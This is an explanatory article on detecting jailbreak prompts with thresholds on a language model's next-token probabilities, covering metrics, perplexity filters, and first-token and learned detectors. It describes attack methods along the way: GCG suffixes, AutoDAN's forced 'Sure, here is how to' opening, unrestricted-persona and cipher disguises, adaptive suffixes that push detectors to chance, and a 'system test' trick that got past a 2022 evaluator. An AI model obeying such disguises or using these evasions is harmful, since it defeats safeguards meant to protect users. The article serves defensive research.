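# Choosing probability thresholds to detect jailbreak prompts from next-token distributions

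## The detection task and the terms it uses

A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a language model give a response that its safety training should prevent. Jailbreak detection is the task of distinguishing these prompts from benign ones, which the model should answer. Benign prompts include harmless ones that mention sensitive subjects. Some detectors use a separate classifier, while others use numbers that the model already computes. Before it writes a word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and these probabilities often differ between jailbreak prompts and ordinary ones. A detector that uses them reduces them to one number and flags the prompt when that number crosses a threshold.

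Choosing a threshold is an old kind of statistical problem, and most of the terms predate language models. The evidence on using thresholds to detect jailbreaks is recent and narrow. Much of it comes from small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), often Llama 2 and Vicuna, both released in 2023.

### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. One run of a prompt through the network, called a forward pass, produces one raw number for each token in the vocabulary. These raw numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and they add up to nothing in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

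probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, give a toy case with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 10, 9 and 1. Subtracting 10 from each logit gives 0, −1 and −9 and doesn't affect the final probabilities, because it scales every exponential by the same factor. The exponentials are then 1, 0.368 and 0.0001, which sum to about 1.368. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001.

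The second example has logits of 10, 8 and 8, which give probabilities of 0.787, 0.106 and 0.106. The highest logit is 10 in both examples, but the highest probability differs because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A detector that uses raw logits can therefore rank the same two prompts differently from one that uses probabilities.

The model writes a reply by picking a token, appending it to the text and running again, so every position in the reply has its own distribution. Detectors mostly use the distributions at the beginning. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the first five positions, reasoning that the prompt influences the distribution most strongly there.

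### Where the prompts come from

Most jailbreak prompts combine a harmful request the attacker wants answered with something that conceals it. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) calls these two parts the query and the disguise. The same few attack families and prompt collections recur in the detection literature.

GCG prompts consist of a harmful request followed by a machine-optimised string of characters that reads as gibberish. AutoDAN prompts put a readable passage, evolved by a genetic algorithm, before the request. PAIR prompts are requests that another language model has rewritten, for instance as role-play. Cipher prompts contain the request in encoded form, along with some encoded examples.

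AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful behaviours, stated outright. JailbreakBench includes a list of 100 harmful goals, some of them from AdvBench, as well as code for running and judging attacks. Researchers take requests from both lists and use an attack method to disguise them. AlpacaEval contains benign, everyday instructions. The samples that Candogan and colleagues print include a request for a Danish recipe and one for help with the surface area of a 20-sided die. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look unsafe, the kind an overcautious model refuses, so a detector that seldom flags AlpacaEval prompts may still flag many of OR-Bench's.

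### Harmful request, attempted jailbreak, successful jailbreak

Papers on jailbreak detection use at least three different labels for the prompts they want to catch. A harmful request is a prompt that asks for something harmful, disguised or not. An attempted jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around the model's safety training, whatever the model then does. A successful jailbreak is an attempt that worked. The labels come apart on quite ordinary cases:

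| Prompt and outcome | Harmful request | Attempted jailbreak | Successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request stated plainly, model refuses | yes | no | no |
| Harmful request in disguise, model refuses | yes | yes | no |
| Harmful request in disguise, model complies | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless request in the same disguise, model answers | no | in form only | no |

The case in the last row is not rare. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes WildJailbreak, a large set of safety training prompts, as containing 82,728 harmful and 78,710 harmless requests in adversarial form. A detector that has learned only to recognise the adversarial form would flag both groups.

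Moderation tools tend to classify the request. *WildGuard* (2024) treats prompt harmfulness, response harmfulness and refusal as separate classification tasks. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) tested WildGuard on prompts alone by leaving the response field empty, and counted a prompt as unsafe whenever WildGuard labelled the request harmful. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) instead labels jailbreak attempts. It gave GPT-5 only the user's side of each conversation and asked whether the user was trying to jailbreak the model. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attempts, and 78.0% when given a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques.

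Studies that use a model's own probabilities often keep only the attack prompts that succeed. Candogan and colleagues ran every attack prompt on the model under test and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to identify the failures, which they discarded. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which tests a guardrail on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, also discards prompts that fail to produce a harmful response. Chen and colleagues filtered their cipher prompts by looking for refusal words in the replies.

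A success label applies to a prompt and a model together. Candogan and colleagues tried the same set of persuasive rewordings, known as PAP prompts, on every model and kept for each model the prompts that worked on it. The same prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in the Vicuna data and be missing from another model's data. Positive examples also become scarcer as models improve. The same team had 590 attack prompts for training on Vicuna and 15 for GPT-4. In preliminary runs for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely succeeded.

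Detection also requires a definition of a successful jailbreak, and *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that the field has no universally adopted standard for one. The *AI Security Leaderboard* team counted a jailbreak as successful only if the response gave specific, actionable guidance towards the attacker's original goal, so generic or hedged answers were failures. JailbreakQR, one of two human-labelled sets in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), has a middle grade for partial success. Its three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people can apply the grades fairly consistently. For a two-class detector, someone must still decide whether partial successes count as successes or failures.

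Matching refusal phrases such as "Sorry" takes the least compute of any way to judge a response, but it can cause a detector to flag many harmless prompts. Candogan and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles several copies of a prompt and checks how many of the replies are refusals. On Llama 2, the version that swaps characters flagged 57.75% of AlpacaEval's harmless prompts when it used phrase matching to identify refusals, and none when it used Llama Guard.

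Candogan and colleagues used attacks that succeeded against one particular model as the positive class. Their negative class was everyday prompts from AlpacaEval and QNLI, a set of short factual questions. Neither class includes jailbreak attempts that the model refused or harmful requests stated plainly. It is hard to say how a refused attempt would score, because the model's reply to it begins like a refusal and may have a quite different first-token distribution. If refused attempts were added to the positive class, its scores would probably spread out and the best threshold would move, even if the model and the scoring method stayed the same.

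### From distribution to decision

The detector uses a formula or a small trained classifier to turn one or more of the model's next-token distributions into a score, then compares the score with the threshold to decide whether to allow or flag the prompt. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a block means that the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's response.

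Chen and colleagues use one of the simplest possible scores, the highest probability in the first next-token distribution, and flag a prompt when its score falls below the threshold. In the two toy distributions from before, the prompt with logits 10, 9 and 1 scores 0.731, and the prompt with logits 10, 8 and 8 scores 0.787. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags only the first prompt. It flags neither at 0.70 and both at 0.80. For other scores, high values are suspicious, so a detector's definition has to include the direction of the comparison.

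### Counting the errors

Every decision has one of four outcomes. A flagged jailbreak prompt is a true positive and a missed one is a false negative. A flagged benign prompt is a false positive, and a benign prompt that goes through is a true negative. The counts below follow from the set sizes and detection rates that Candogan and colleagues report for their detector on Vicuna 13B:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
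|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 820 | 55 | 875 |
| Benign prompts | 283 | 2,117 | 2,400 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector flags, 820 out of 875, or 93.7%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags, 283 out of 2,400, or 11.8%. The true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR, or 88.2%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so doubling the number of benign prompts would not change the TPR. Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR, about 91%.

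These rates depend on whether the labels mark jailbreak attempts or successful jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues measure both kinds of failure. Their pass guardrail rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail lets through, which is one minus the TPR if attempts are the positive class. Their attack success rate counts only attempts that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful response from the model. An attempt that passes the guardrail but is refused by the model raises the pass guardrail rate but not the attack success rate. "False positive rate" can also be ambiguous, because it may describe a judge of attack success rather than a jailbreak detector. The automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* had an FPR of 2.3%, which is the share of failed jailbreaks it marked as successes, not an error rate on harmless prompts.

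Moving the threshold trades TPR against FPR. Both are 100% if the detector flags everything and 0% if it flags nothing. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random jailbreak prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one. Suppose two jailbreak prompts have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign prompts have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The jailbreak prompt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information about whether a prompt is a jailbreak has an AUC of 0.5.

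An AUC far below 0.5 means that the score distinguishes jailbreak prompts from benign ones but ranks them in the wrong order. When Chen and colleagues used first-token probability without the extra instruction that their full method adds to each prompt, the AUC against AutoDAN prompts was 0.89 on Llama 2 13B and 0.05 on Vicuna 13B. On Vicuna, the jailbreak prompt was scored as less suspicious than the benign one in about 95% of pairs. Reversing the comparison would raise the AUC to 0.95 on Vicuna but lower it to 0.11 on Llama 2.

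The AUC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well a detector performs at the one it uses. *SafeDream* (2026) reports both kinds of measurement. Its comparison of guardrails uses each one's default threshold to decide when a conversation is flagged, and the continuous confidence score to compute the AUC. The two measurements can rank detectors differently. Against AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 7B, Chen and colleagues' full method had an AUC of 0.80. A filter on perplexity, which measures how improbable the prompt's text is under a language model, had an AUC of 0.75. In the rates they report for the same test, their method caught 68% of the jailbreak prompts at an FPR of 23%, and the perplexity filter caught 93% at an FPR of 39%. The perplexity filter had the higher balanced accuracy because the gap between its two rates was wider.

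A detector's reported rates depend on the chosen score, threshold and test prompts. The 93.7% in the table above is pooled across attack types. With the same score and threshold, Candogan and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the GCG prompts and 79% of the PAIR prompts, and their test set had twice as many GCG prompts as PAIR prompts. If nearly all the attacks had come from PAIR, the TPR would have been close to 80%.

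## Scores read from the probabilities of the model's reply

The first probability scores for jailbreak detection were computed from the prompt. A language model computes a next-token distribution at every position in a prompt, so it gives a probability to each token the user typed. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. Chen and colleagues credit its use against jailbreaks to two 2023 papers, one by Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas and one by Neel Jain and colleagues. Some attacks easily evade perplexity-based detection, and Candogan and colleagues give that as their reason for using the reply's distributions instead.

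### Perplexity of the prompt

For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all the tokens before it))

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001, to a ten-token prompt of this kind, the perplexity rises to 1,000. This is roughly how a perplexity filter catches GCG prompts, whose suffixes were 20 tokens long in Chen and colleagues' runs. But perplexity is an average, so adding the same 20 tokens to 480 tokens of ordinary text, each with a probability of 0.1, would raise it only to about 13.

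Fluent attacks don't contain an improbable stretch. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity filtering on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight model from 2023. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 against GCG, between 0.70 and 0.82 against AutoDAN, about 0.5 against hand-written jailbreaks that set the user's instructions against the model's safety training, and below 0.03 against cipher prompts. Cipher prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples, which makes them more predictable than benign text, so a perplexity threshold low enough to flag them would also flag almost every benign prompt.

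Candogan and colleagues tested the filter at a single threshold, the highest perplexity among AdvBench's plainly worded requests. It caught 98.6% of GCG prompts on Llama 2 7B and 75.3% on Vicuna 13B, but no AutoDAN prompts on either model. Missing every AutoDAN prompt is compatible with Chen and colleagues' AUC of 0.70 or more, because AutoDAN prompts can be somewhat less predictable than benign ones and still all fall below such a high threshold. The high threshold also meant that the filter flagged only 0.25% of AlpacaEval's prompts and about 3% of QNLI's. The same results table gives a 100% detection rate for PAIR prompts on Vicuna, which is hard to believe because the paper's text lists PAIR among the attacks that avoid perplexity filters.

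### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues' full method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), makes two additions to their first-token score, in which a low top probability is suspicious. FJD puts a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt. It then divides every logit by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax:

score = the highest value of softmax(logits ÷ temperature)

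The score uses a temperature because some models, including Llama 2, can assign the first token a probability very close to 1 on both jailbreak and benign prompts, which makes it hard to separate them with a threshold.

Changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable for a single prompt, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher score. At a temperature of 1, the toy prompt with logits 10, 9 and 1 scores 0.731 and the one with logits 10, 8 and 8 scores 0.787. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 5, 4.5 and 0.5 for the first prompt and 5, 4 and 4 for the second, and the scores become 0.618 and 0.576. The first prompt now scores higher, and the order flips at a temperature of about 1.45. A higher temperature shrinks all the gaps between logits, and the second prompt's two tokens with logits of 8 together gain more probability from this than the first prompt's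 token with a logit of 9.

A threshold is therefore specific to one temperature. A threshold of 0.75 flags only the first toy prompt at a temperature of 1, but flags both at 2. To flag only one prompt at 2, the threshold must be between 0.576 and 0.618, and it then flags the second prompt. Chen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that worked best on their training data, so the temperature is also fitted to labelled prompts. They found that small changes around the chosen value made little difference to the AUC.

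Their tests on the 7B models measure each addition separately. All the figures are AUCs:

| Model and attack | Confidence alone | With temperature | With instruction | With both (FJD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Guanaco 7B, AutoDAN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B, cipher | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
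| Vicuna 7B, cipher | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Guanaco 7B, cipher | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The instruction accounts for most of the improvement in detection, especially where confidence alone ranks prompts in the wrong order. On the 13B models, confidence with a tuned temperature had AUCs against AutoDAN of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for Vicuna. Adding the instruction raised them to 0.92 and 0.94.

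Vicuna's 0.05 comes from comparing the score in the wrong direction. As a result, without the instruction, the first-token detector on Vicuna 13B caught about 3% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged about 95% of benign ones. With the instruction, it caught 95% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged 12% of benign ones.

Choosing the direction separately for each model would not be enough. On Vicuna 7B, first-token confidence with a tuned temperature had these AUCs against four attacks:

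| Attack | Flag low confidence | Flag high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| AutoDAN | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Cipher | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.85 | 0.15 |

AdvPrompter is an attack in which one language model writes readable jailbreak text for another. Each AUC in the second column is one minus the AUC in the first. Whether the detector flags high or low confidence on this model, it scores two of the four attacks as safer than ordinary prompts. A rule that flagged both unusually high and unusually low confidence would need two cut-offs.

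The wording of the attack may explain the high confidence. The AutoDAN prompt that Chen and colleagues print tells the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to". A model that follows this instruction has hardly any choice of first token. An everyday question can be answered with many different openings, so the model may well be less certain of its first token when the prompt is benign.

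The affirmative instruction doesn't always help. On Vicuna 13B it lowered the AUC against AdvPrompter from 0.90 to 0.72, and on Guanaco 13B it slightly lowered the AUC against AutoDAN. The wording also matters. Chen and colleagues tried four other instructions on Llama 2 7B, and all four raised the AUC against AutoDAN, to between 0.92 and 0.96. Against cipher prompts, three of the four did worse than no instruction. One of the four, "Let's think step by step", has nothing to do with safety but still reached 0.96 on AutoDAN. Chen and colleagues also trained an instruction made of numerical vectors instead of words to raise confidence on benign prompts and lower it on GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna 7B this raised the AUC against AutoDAN from 0.80 to nearly 1.

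FJD adds very little computation, since the model has to produce the first distribution anyway. In Chen and colleagues' timing test on Llama 2, a set of benign prompts took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 without. The instruction stays in the prompt, so the model replies to a slightly different text. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies, the win rate rose from 9.4 to 19.6. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which also uses a judge model, the score fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

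An attacker who knows the model and the detector can also optimise a suffix against the score. Such an attack on Vicuna 7B lowered FJD's AUC to 0.48, which is no better than chance. When Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes in the same way on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then tried them on Vicuna, FJD detected them much more easily, with AUCs of about 0.9.

### Entropy and the TokenSAR score

The highest probability carries no information about how the remaining probability is spread. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

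entropy = −the sum of p(token) × log p(token) over the whole vocabulary

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the toy prompt with logits 10, 9 and 1 has an entropy of 0.583, and the one with logits 10, 8 and 8 has an entropy of 0.666. The second prompt also has the higher top probability. So even at a temperature of 1, a detector that looks for low confidence ranks the first prompt as more suspicious, while one that looks for high entropy ranks the second as more suspicious.

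Candogan and colleagues plotted the entropy of the distribution over the reply's first token for 1,000 randomly chosen benign and attacked prompts and found it was higher for the attacked ones. There were usually one or two likely first tokens after a benign prompt and more after an attacked one.

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, published in the Findings of the EACL conference, built a detector named SENTRY on a related score. The score, TokenSAR, comes from earlier work on spotting hallucinated answers. SENTRY lets the model generate ten tokens, taking the most probable token each time, and then computes

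TokenSAR = the sum of weight × (−ln p(token)) over the ten generated tokens

The weight reflects how much a token matters to the meaning. SENTRY removes the token from its sentence, uses averaged word vectors to measure how similar the shortened sentence is to the full one, and subtracts that similarity from 1 to get the token's importance. It then divides each importance by the total so that the weights add up to 1. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would give a TokenSAR of 0.43. This is higher than the unweighted average of 0.34 because the least certain token has the largest weight.

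Despite its name, the "predictive entropy" score uses only the probability of each token the model generated, not the entropy of any next-token distribution. SENTRY always takes the most probable token, so this is the highest probability in the distribution, which FJD also uses at the first position. TokenSAR is in effect a weighted average of the negative logarithm of this probability over ten positions, so a higher value means lower confidence and is more suspicious. A TokenSAR of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86, and 0.44 corresponds to 0.64.

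Rubenbauer and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 50 prompts from each of three groups: benign prompts written by DeepSeek-V3, plain harmful requests from AdvBench, and disguised versions of those requests. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of each group. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the same as the TPR) and precision, the share of flagged prompts that are positive.

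| Model | Benign | Plain harmful | Disguised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
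| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | not reported |

The disguised requests score far above the benign prompts on six of the models, but below them on Vicuna and Falcon3. The two reversals probably have different causes. The attack never worked on Falcon3, so Falcon3's low scores come from confident refusals. On Vicuna the attack worked 96% of the time according to a keyword check, though Rubenbauer and colleagues consider that check poorly suited to the model.

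Llama 2 refused every plain harmful request, and those prompts have a score of 0.01, well below the scores of benign prompts. A detector of this type may therefore rate a refused jailbreak attempt as safer than an everyday question. This is not a problem when the aim is to catch attempts that succeed, but it rules out using the score to detect harmful requests in general.

SENTRY sets its threshold at the upper quartile of the benign scores, so about a quarter of those benign prompts score above it. On Llama 3 8B it caught all 50 disguised requests with a precision of 0.72, which means it wrongly flagged about 19 of the other 100 prompts. Weighting the tokens, as TokenSAR does, helped on most models. On Llama 3 8B, TokenSAR had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for plain averaging of −ln p. The two tied on Llama 2, and plain averaging did better on Vicuna, with 0.67 against 0.45.

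These numbers come from a narrow class of attacks. For each model, the 50 disguised requests share one disguise and differ only in the request itself. For most models, the disguise combines a persona with no restrictions, colour names inserted at intervals, an invitation to talk in cipher and a ban on the usual words of refusal. On the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the disguised requests' scores are both 0.81, which suggests that the first ten tokens of the reply were nearly the same whatever the request was. A second test applied the same disguises to requests from XSTest, a set built to expose excessive refusals, with 200 prompts per group. F1 on the disguised class was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the Llama and Mistral models, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3.

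The benign scores are also less settled than the table suggests. Rubenbauer and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from a public dataset and treated those it didn't refuse as benign. The upper quartile of the benign scores was 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the original 50 prompts. They regard the two sets of results as similar enough, but the gap is large for choosing a threshold. A threshold of 0.21 would probably flag more than half of the new benign prompts, whose interquartile mean was 0.24, and a threshold of 0.34 would miss about a quarter of the disguised requests.

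### Boundaries learned from many probabilities

FJD and SENTRY each use a fixed formula with only a few settings to tune. The alternative is to train a classifier on many probabilities so it learns which patterns are associated with jailbreaks.

Candogan and colleagues' detector, Single Pass Detection (SPD), records −log p for the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions of the reply, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. It computes the probabilities over the whole vocabulary before it selects the top 50. Candogan and colleagues count this as a single forward pass, although the model has to generate a few tokens to reach the fifth position.

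The 250 numbers go into a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two sets of labelled examples. SPD uses an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which measures how close a new prompt's numbers are to those of stored training prompts:

score = b + the sum of a × y × exp(−γ × squared distance to the training prompt)

Here y is +1 for a jailbreak prompt and −1 for a benign one. Training sets the weights a and the constant b, and γ controls how quickly a training prompt's influence fades with distance. A new prompt that resembles known jailbreaks gets a positive score. The boundary can take almost any shape in the 250-dimensional space, so SPD can in principle flag both very high and very low confidence, which a single cut-off on FJD's score cannot do.

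The output is still a single number compared with a threshold, usually 0 for an SVM. Moving the threshold trades TPR against FPR, as it does with a simpler score.

On Llama 2 7B, SPD caught 99.75% of GCG prompts and all the AutoDAN prompts, and it flagged 0.25% of AlpacaEval's prompts and none of QNLI's. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 96% of AutoDAN prompts and 84% of the 25 PAP prompts, in addition to the 99% of GCG prompts and 79% of PAIR prompts mentioned earlier, and it flagged about 12% of each benign set. The results for the two models differ mainly in the false positive rate, which was more than 40 times as high on Vicuna with the same features and the same type of classifier.

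Commercial interfaces often return only the few most probable tokens, so Candogan and colleagues also built a version that uses the top 5 tokens at 25 positions:

| Model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

The restriction barely affected Llama 2 but lowered Vicuna's TPR by about 15 percentage points. The GPT-4 figure is based on 40 attack prompts. The detector caught all 25 AutoDAN prompts but only nine of the 15 GCG prompts.

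*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented a simpler learned detector, MULI, which uses only the first position of the reply but every token in the vocabulary. Hu, Piet and colleagues began by sampling 100 replies to each prompt and using the share of refusals as the score. That is far too slow for real use, and it has a problem at low false positive rates. If all 100 replies to one benign prompt are refusals, that prompt has the maximum score, and no threshold can exclude it without excluding every toxic prompt as well. On 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, this score caught half the toxic prompts at an FPR of 10% and none at 1%.

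The logit of a single token at the start of the reply did better at the strict end. Llama 2's refusals often begin with "I", and the logit for "I" alone caught 24% of the toxic prompts with no false positives among the 100 benign ones. The full detector extends this idea to the whole vocabulary. It turns each token's probability into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), rescales these using the mean and standard deviation from the training data, and adds them up:

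score = b + the sum of weight × rescaled log-odds over the whole vocabulary

Hu and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression with a penalty on their total size, which pushes many of them to zero. Each remaining weight gives the direction and strength of one token's contribution, so this boundary is much easier to inspect than SPD's.

Their results on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that users typed into a chatbot, show what happens when only the threshold moves. The model, score and weights are the same in every row:

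| Allowed FPR | TPR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 81.2% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% |
| 0.01% | 24.0% |

The ToxicChat test set had 4,721 benign prompts, so an FPR of 0.1% allows four false flags and 0.01% allows none. At 0.1%, Llama Guard caught 5.3% of the toxic prompts, OpenAI's moderation service caught 6.1%, and the logit for "Cannot" alone caught 8.3%. On a second set, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, MULI caught 66.9% at the same FPR and OpenAI's service caught 63.7%.

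MULI's positive class is toxic prompts, and only 91 of the 362 in the ToxicChat test set are jailbreaks. The 42.5% TPR therefore mostly measures how well the first token can be used to detect plainly worded harmful or offensive requests, and the TPR on jailbreaks alone could be quite different.

### Why the distributions differ

The most developed explanation is suppressed refusal. Safety training raises the probability of a refusal on harmful requests, and a jailbreak may lower it again without removing it completely. The distribution over the reply's first token then splits between complying and refusing, which lowers the top probability and raises the entropy. Hu and colleagues found that refusal tokens had higher logits on toxic prompts than on benign ones, including when the reply was unlikely to start with a refusal. This supports the first half of the explanation, but they measured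 toxic prompts in general, not jailbreaks in particular.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked the balance between refusal and compliance during jailbreaks on a Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and a Gemma model. At each token position, they subtracted the mean logit of a fixed list of refusal words from that of a fixed list of compliance words. Over the first five tokens of the reply, this margin separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.77. It also agreed with measurements of refusal inside the network in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack.

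Park and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed, so that result doesn't establish why jailbreak prompts differ from benign ones. Some of their findings also fit suppressed refusal rather poorly. A sustained swing from compliance at the start to refusal during generation occurred in 40% of failed attempts but only 8% of successful ones. Even so, a successful jailbreak may still keep some probability on refusal. They also warn that the same margin means different things on Qwen and on Llama, and that its sign on benign prompts depends on prompt format. A threshold of zero would therefore not be a natural boundary shared by all models.

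Rubenbauer and colleagues use the suppressed-refusal idea to explain the results for Vicuna. They argue that their detector exploits a by-product of safety training and so cannot work on a model with little of it. But by their keyword check, Mistral complied with 62% of the plain harmful requests, which suggests weak safety training, and its scores still clearly separate disguised requests from benign prompts. This is only weak evidence against their explanation because the keyword check is unreliable for Mistral, but something other than refusal could be producing the separation.

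One possible explanation, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that jailbreak prompts are unlike anything in the training data, which would spread the model's probability over many possible openings to its reply. Rubenbauer and colleagues start from a similar assumption. Prompts containing random colour names or ciphers are certainly unusual. If their unfamiliarity is the cause, harmless requests disguised the same way should also get suspicious scores. Neither team tested this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

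Chen and colleagues favor an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. They propose that the jailbreak text draws most of the attention, which makes the first token less certain and weakens the effect of the affirmative instruction. To test part of this, they estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the first token on Vicuna 7B, and found that the instruction contributed more on benign prompts than on jailbreak prompts. This correlation fits their explanation, but they call their findings on the cause preliminary.

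All three accounts predict lower confidence on jailbreak prompts, but the GCG result on Vicuna 7B contradicts them. GCG's gibberish suffixes are extremely unfamiliar text, and Chen and colleagues list gibberish suffixes among their examples of text that captures attention. Yet the AUC of 0.03 means Vicuna was more confident on the GCG prompt than on the benign one in about 97% of pairs. The three accounts therefore apply to, at most, some combinations of model and attack.

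Candogan and colleagues saw logits shift downward when they added a GCG suffix to a harmful request, and they offer an intuition for this, though not a proof. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a target opening, such as "Sure", as probable as possible, by minimising −log p("Sure"). The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of "Sure" is p("Sure") − 1, which is negative, and with respect to any other token's logit it is that token's probability, which is positive. A gradient descent step on the logits would therefore raise the logit of "Sure" and lower all the others. The argument has an obvious gap, since the attacker changes the prompt and can't adjust the logits directly.

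The argument is also consistent with either a rise or a fall in confidence. Suppose the model is almost certain to refuse at first. As the attack raises the probability of "Sure", the distribution becomes more even and its entropy rises. If the attack continues until "Sure" is almost certain, entropy falls again. An attack that stops partway would look like the low-confidence jailbreaks on Llama 2, while one that continues to this point would look like the high-confidence ones on Vicuna. This would explain the reversed AUCs, but it is speculation. Testing it would require recording the first-token distribution at each step of an attack's optimisation.

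## Scores read from a model asked to judge the prompt

FJD, SENTRY and similar detectors score a prompt by how the model starts to answer it, so a confident refusal can look much like a confident harmless answer. A second family of detectors puts the prompt inside a question, such as "Is this message harmful?", and asks a judge model. The score comes from the next-token probabilities that the judge assigns to a few possible answers. The judge can be the model that will later reply to the user or a separate one. A judge fine-tuned for this task is usually called a guard model.

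### The 2022 prompt evaluator

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the co-founders of Aligned AI, proposed an early version of this method in 2022, soon after people began to jailbreak ChatGPT. They told ChatGPT to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, and told it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts it would see. They then asked whether it would pass a given prompt to a chatbot, and it had to answer yes or no and then explain its thinking step by step.

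The evaluator rejected a request for a poem about burglary and a request for a drug recipe hidden in a story about the Oracle at Delphi. It allowed a question about the time in Genua. It also rejected a prompt that asked the chatbot to act as a Linux terminal. Armstrong and Gorman counted that rejection as a success, though many people would consider the prompt harmless. They had only limited access to ChatGPT and measured no error rates. They estimated a 95% probability that someone would break this exact version within a week. In the comments, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, got unsafe text past the evaluator by claiming that the prompt was a system test and that the correct answer was yes.

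The evaluator was more cautious than OpenAI's own filter, and one reader argued that this was the goal. Barnes replied that OpenAI could have made its classifier equally cautious by adjusting the threshold. A written yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the only way to make this evaluator stricter or more lenient is to reword the question.

When the model answers "yes" or "no" before giving an explanation, that explanation comes too late to affect the decision. A detector can therefore stop at the first token and use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score.

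### Stated confidence and token probability

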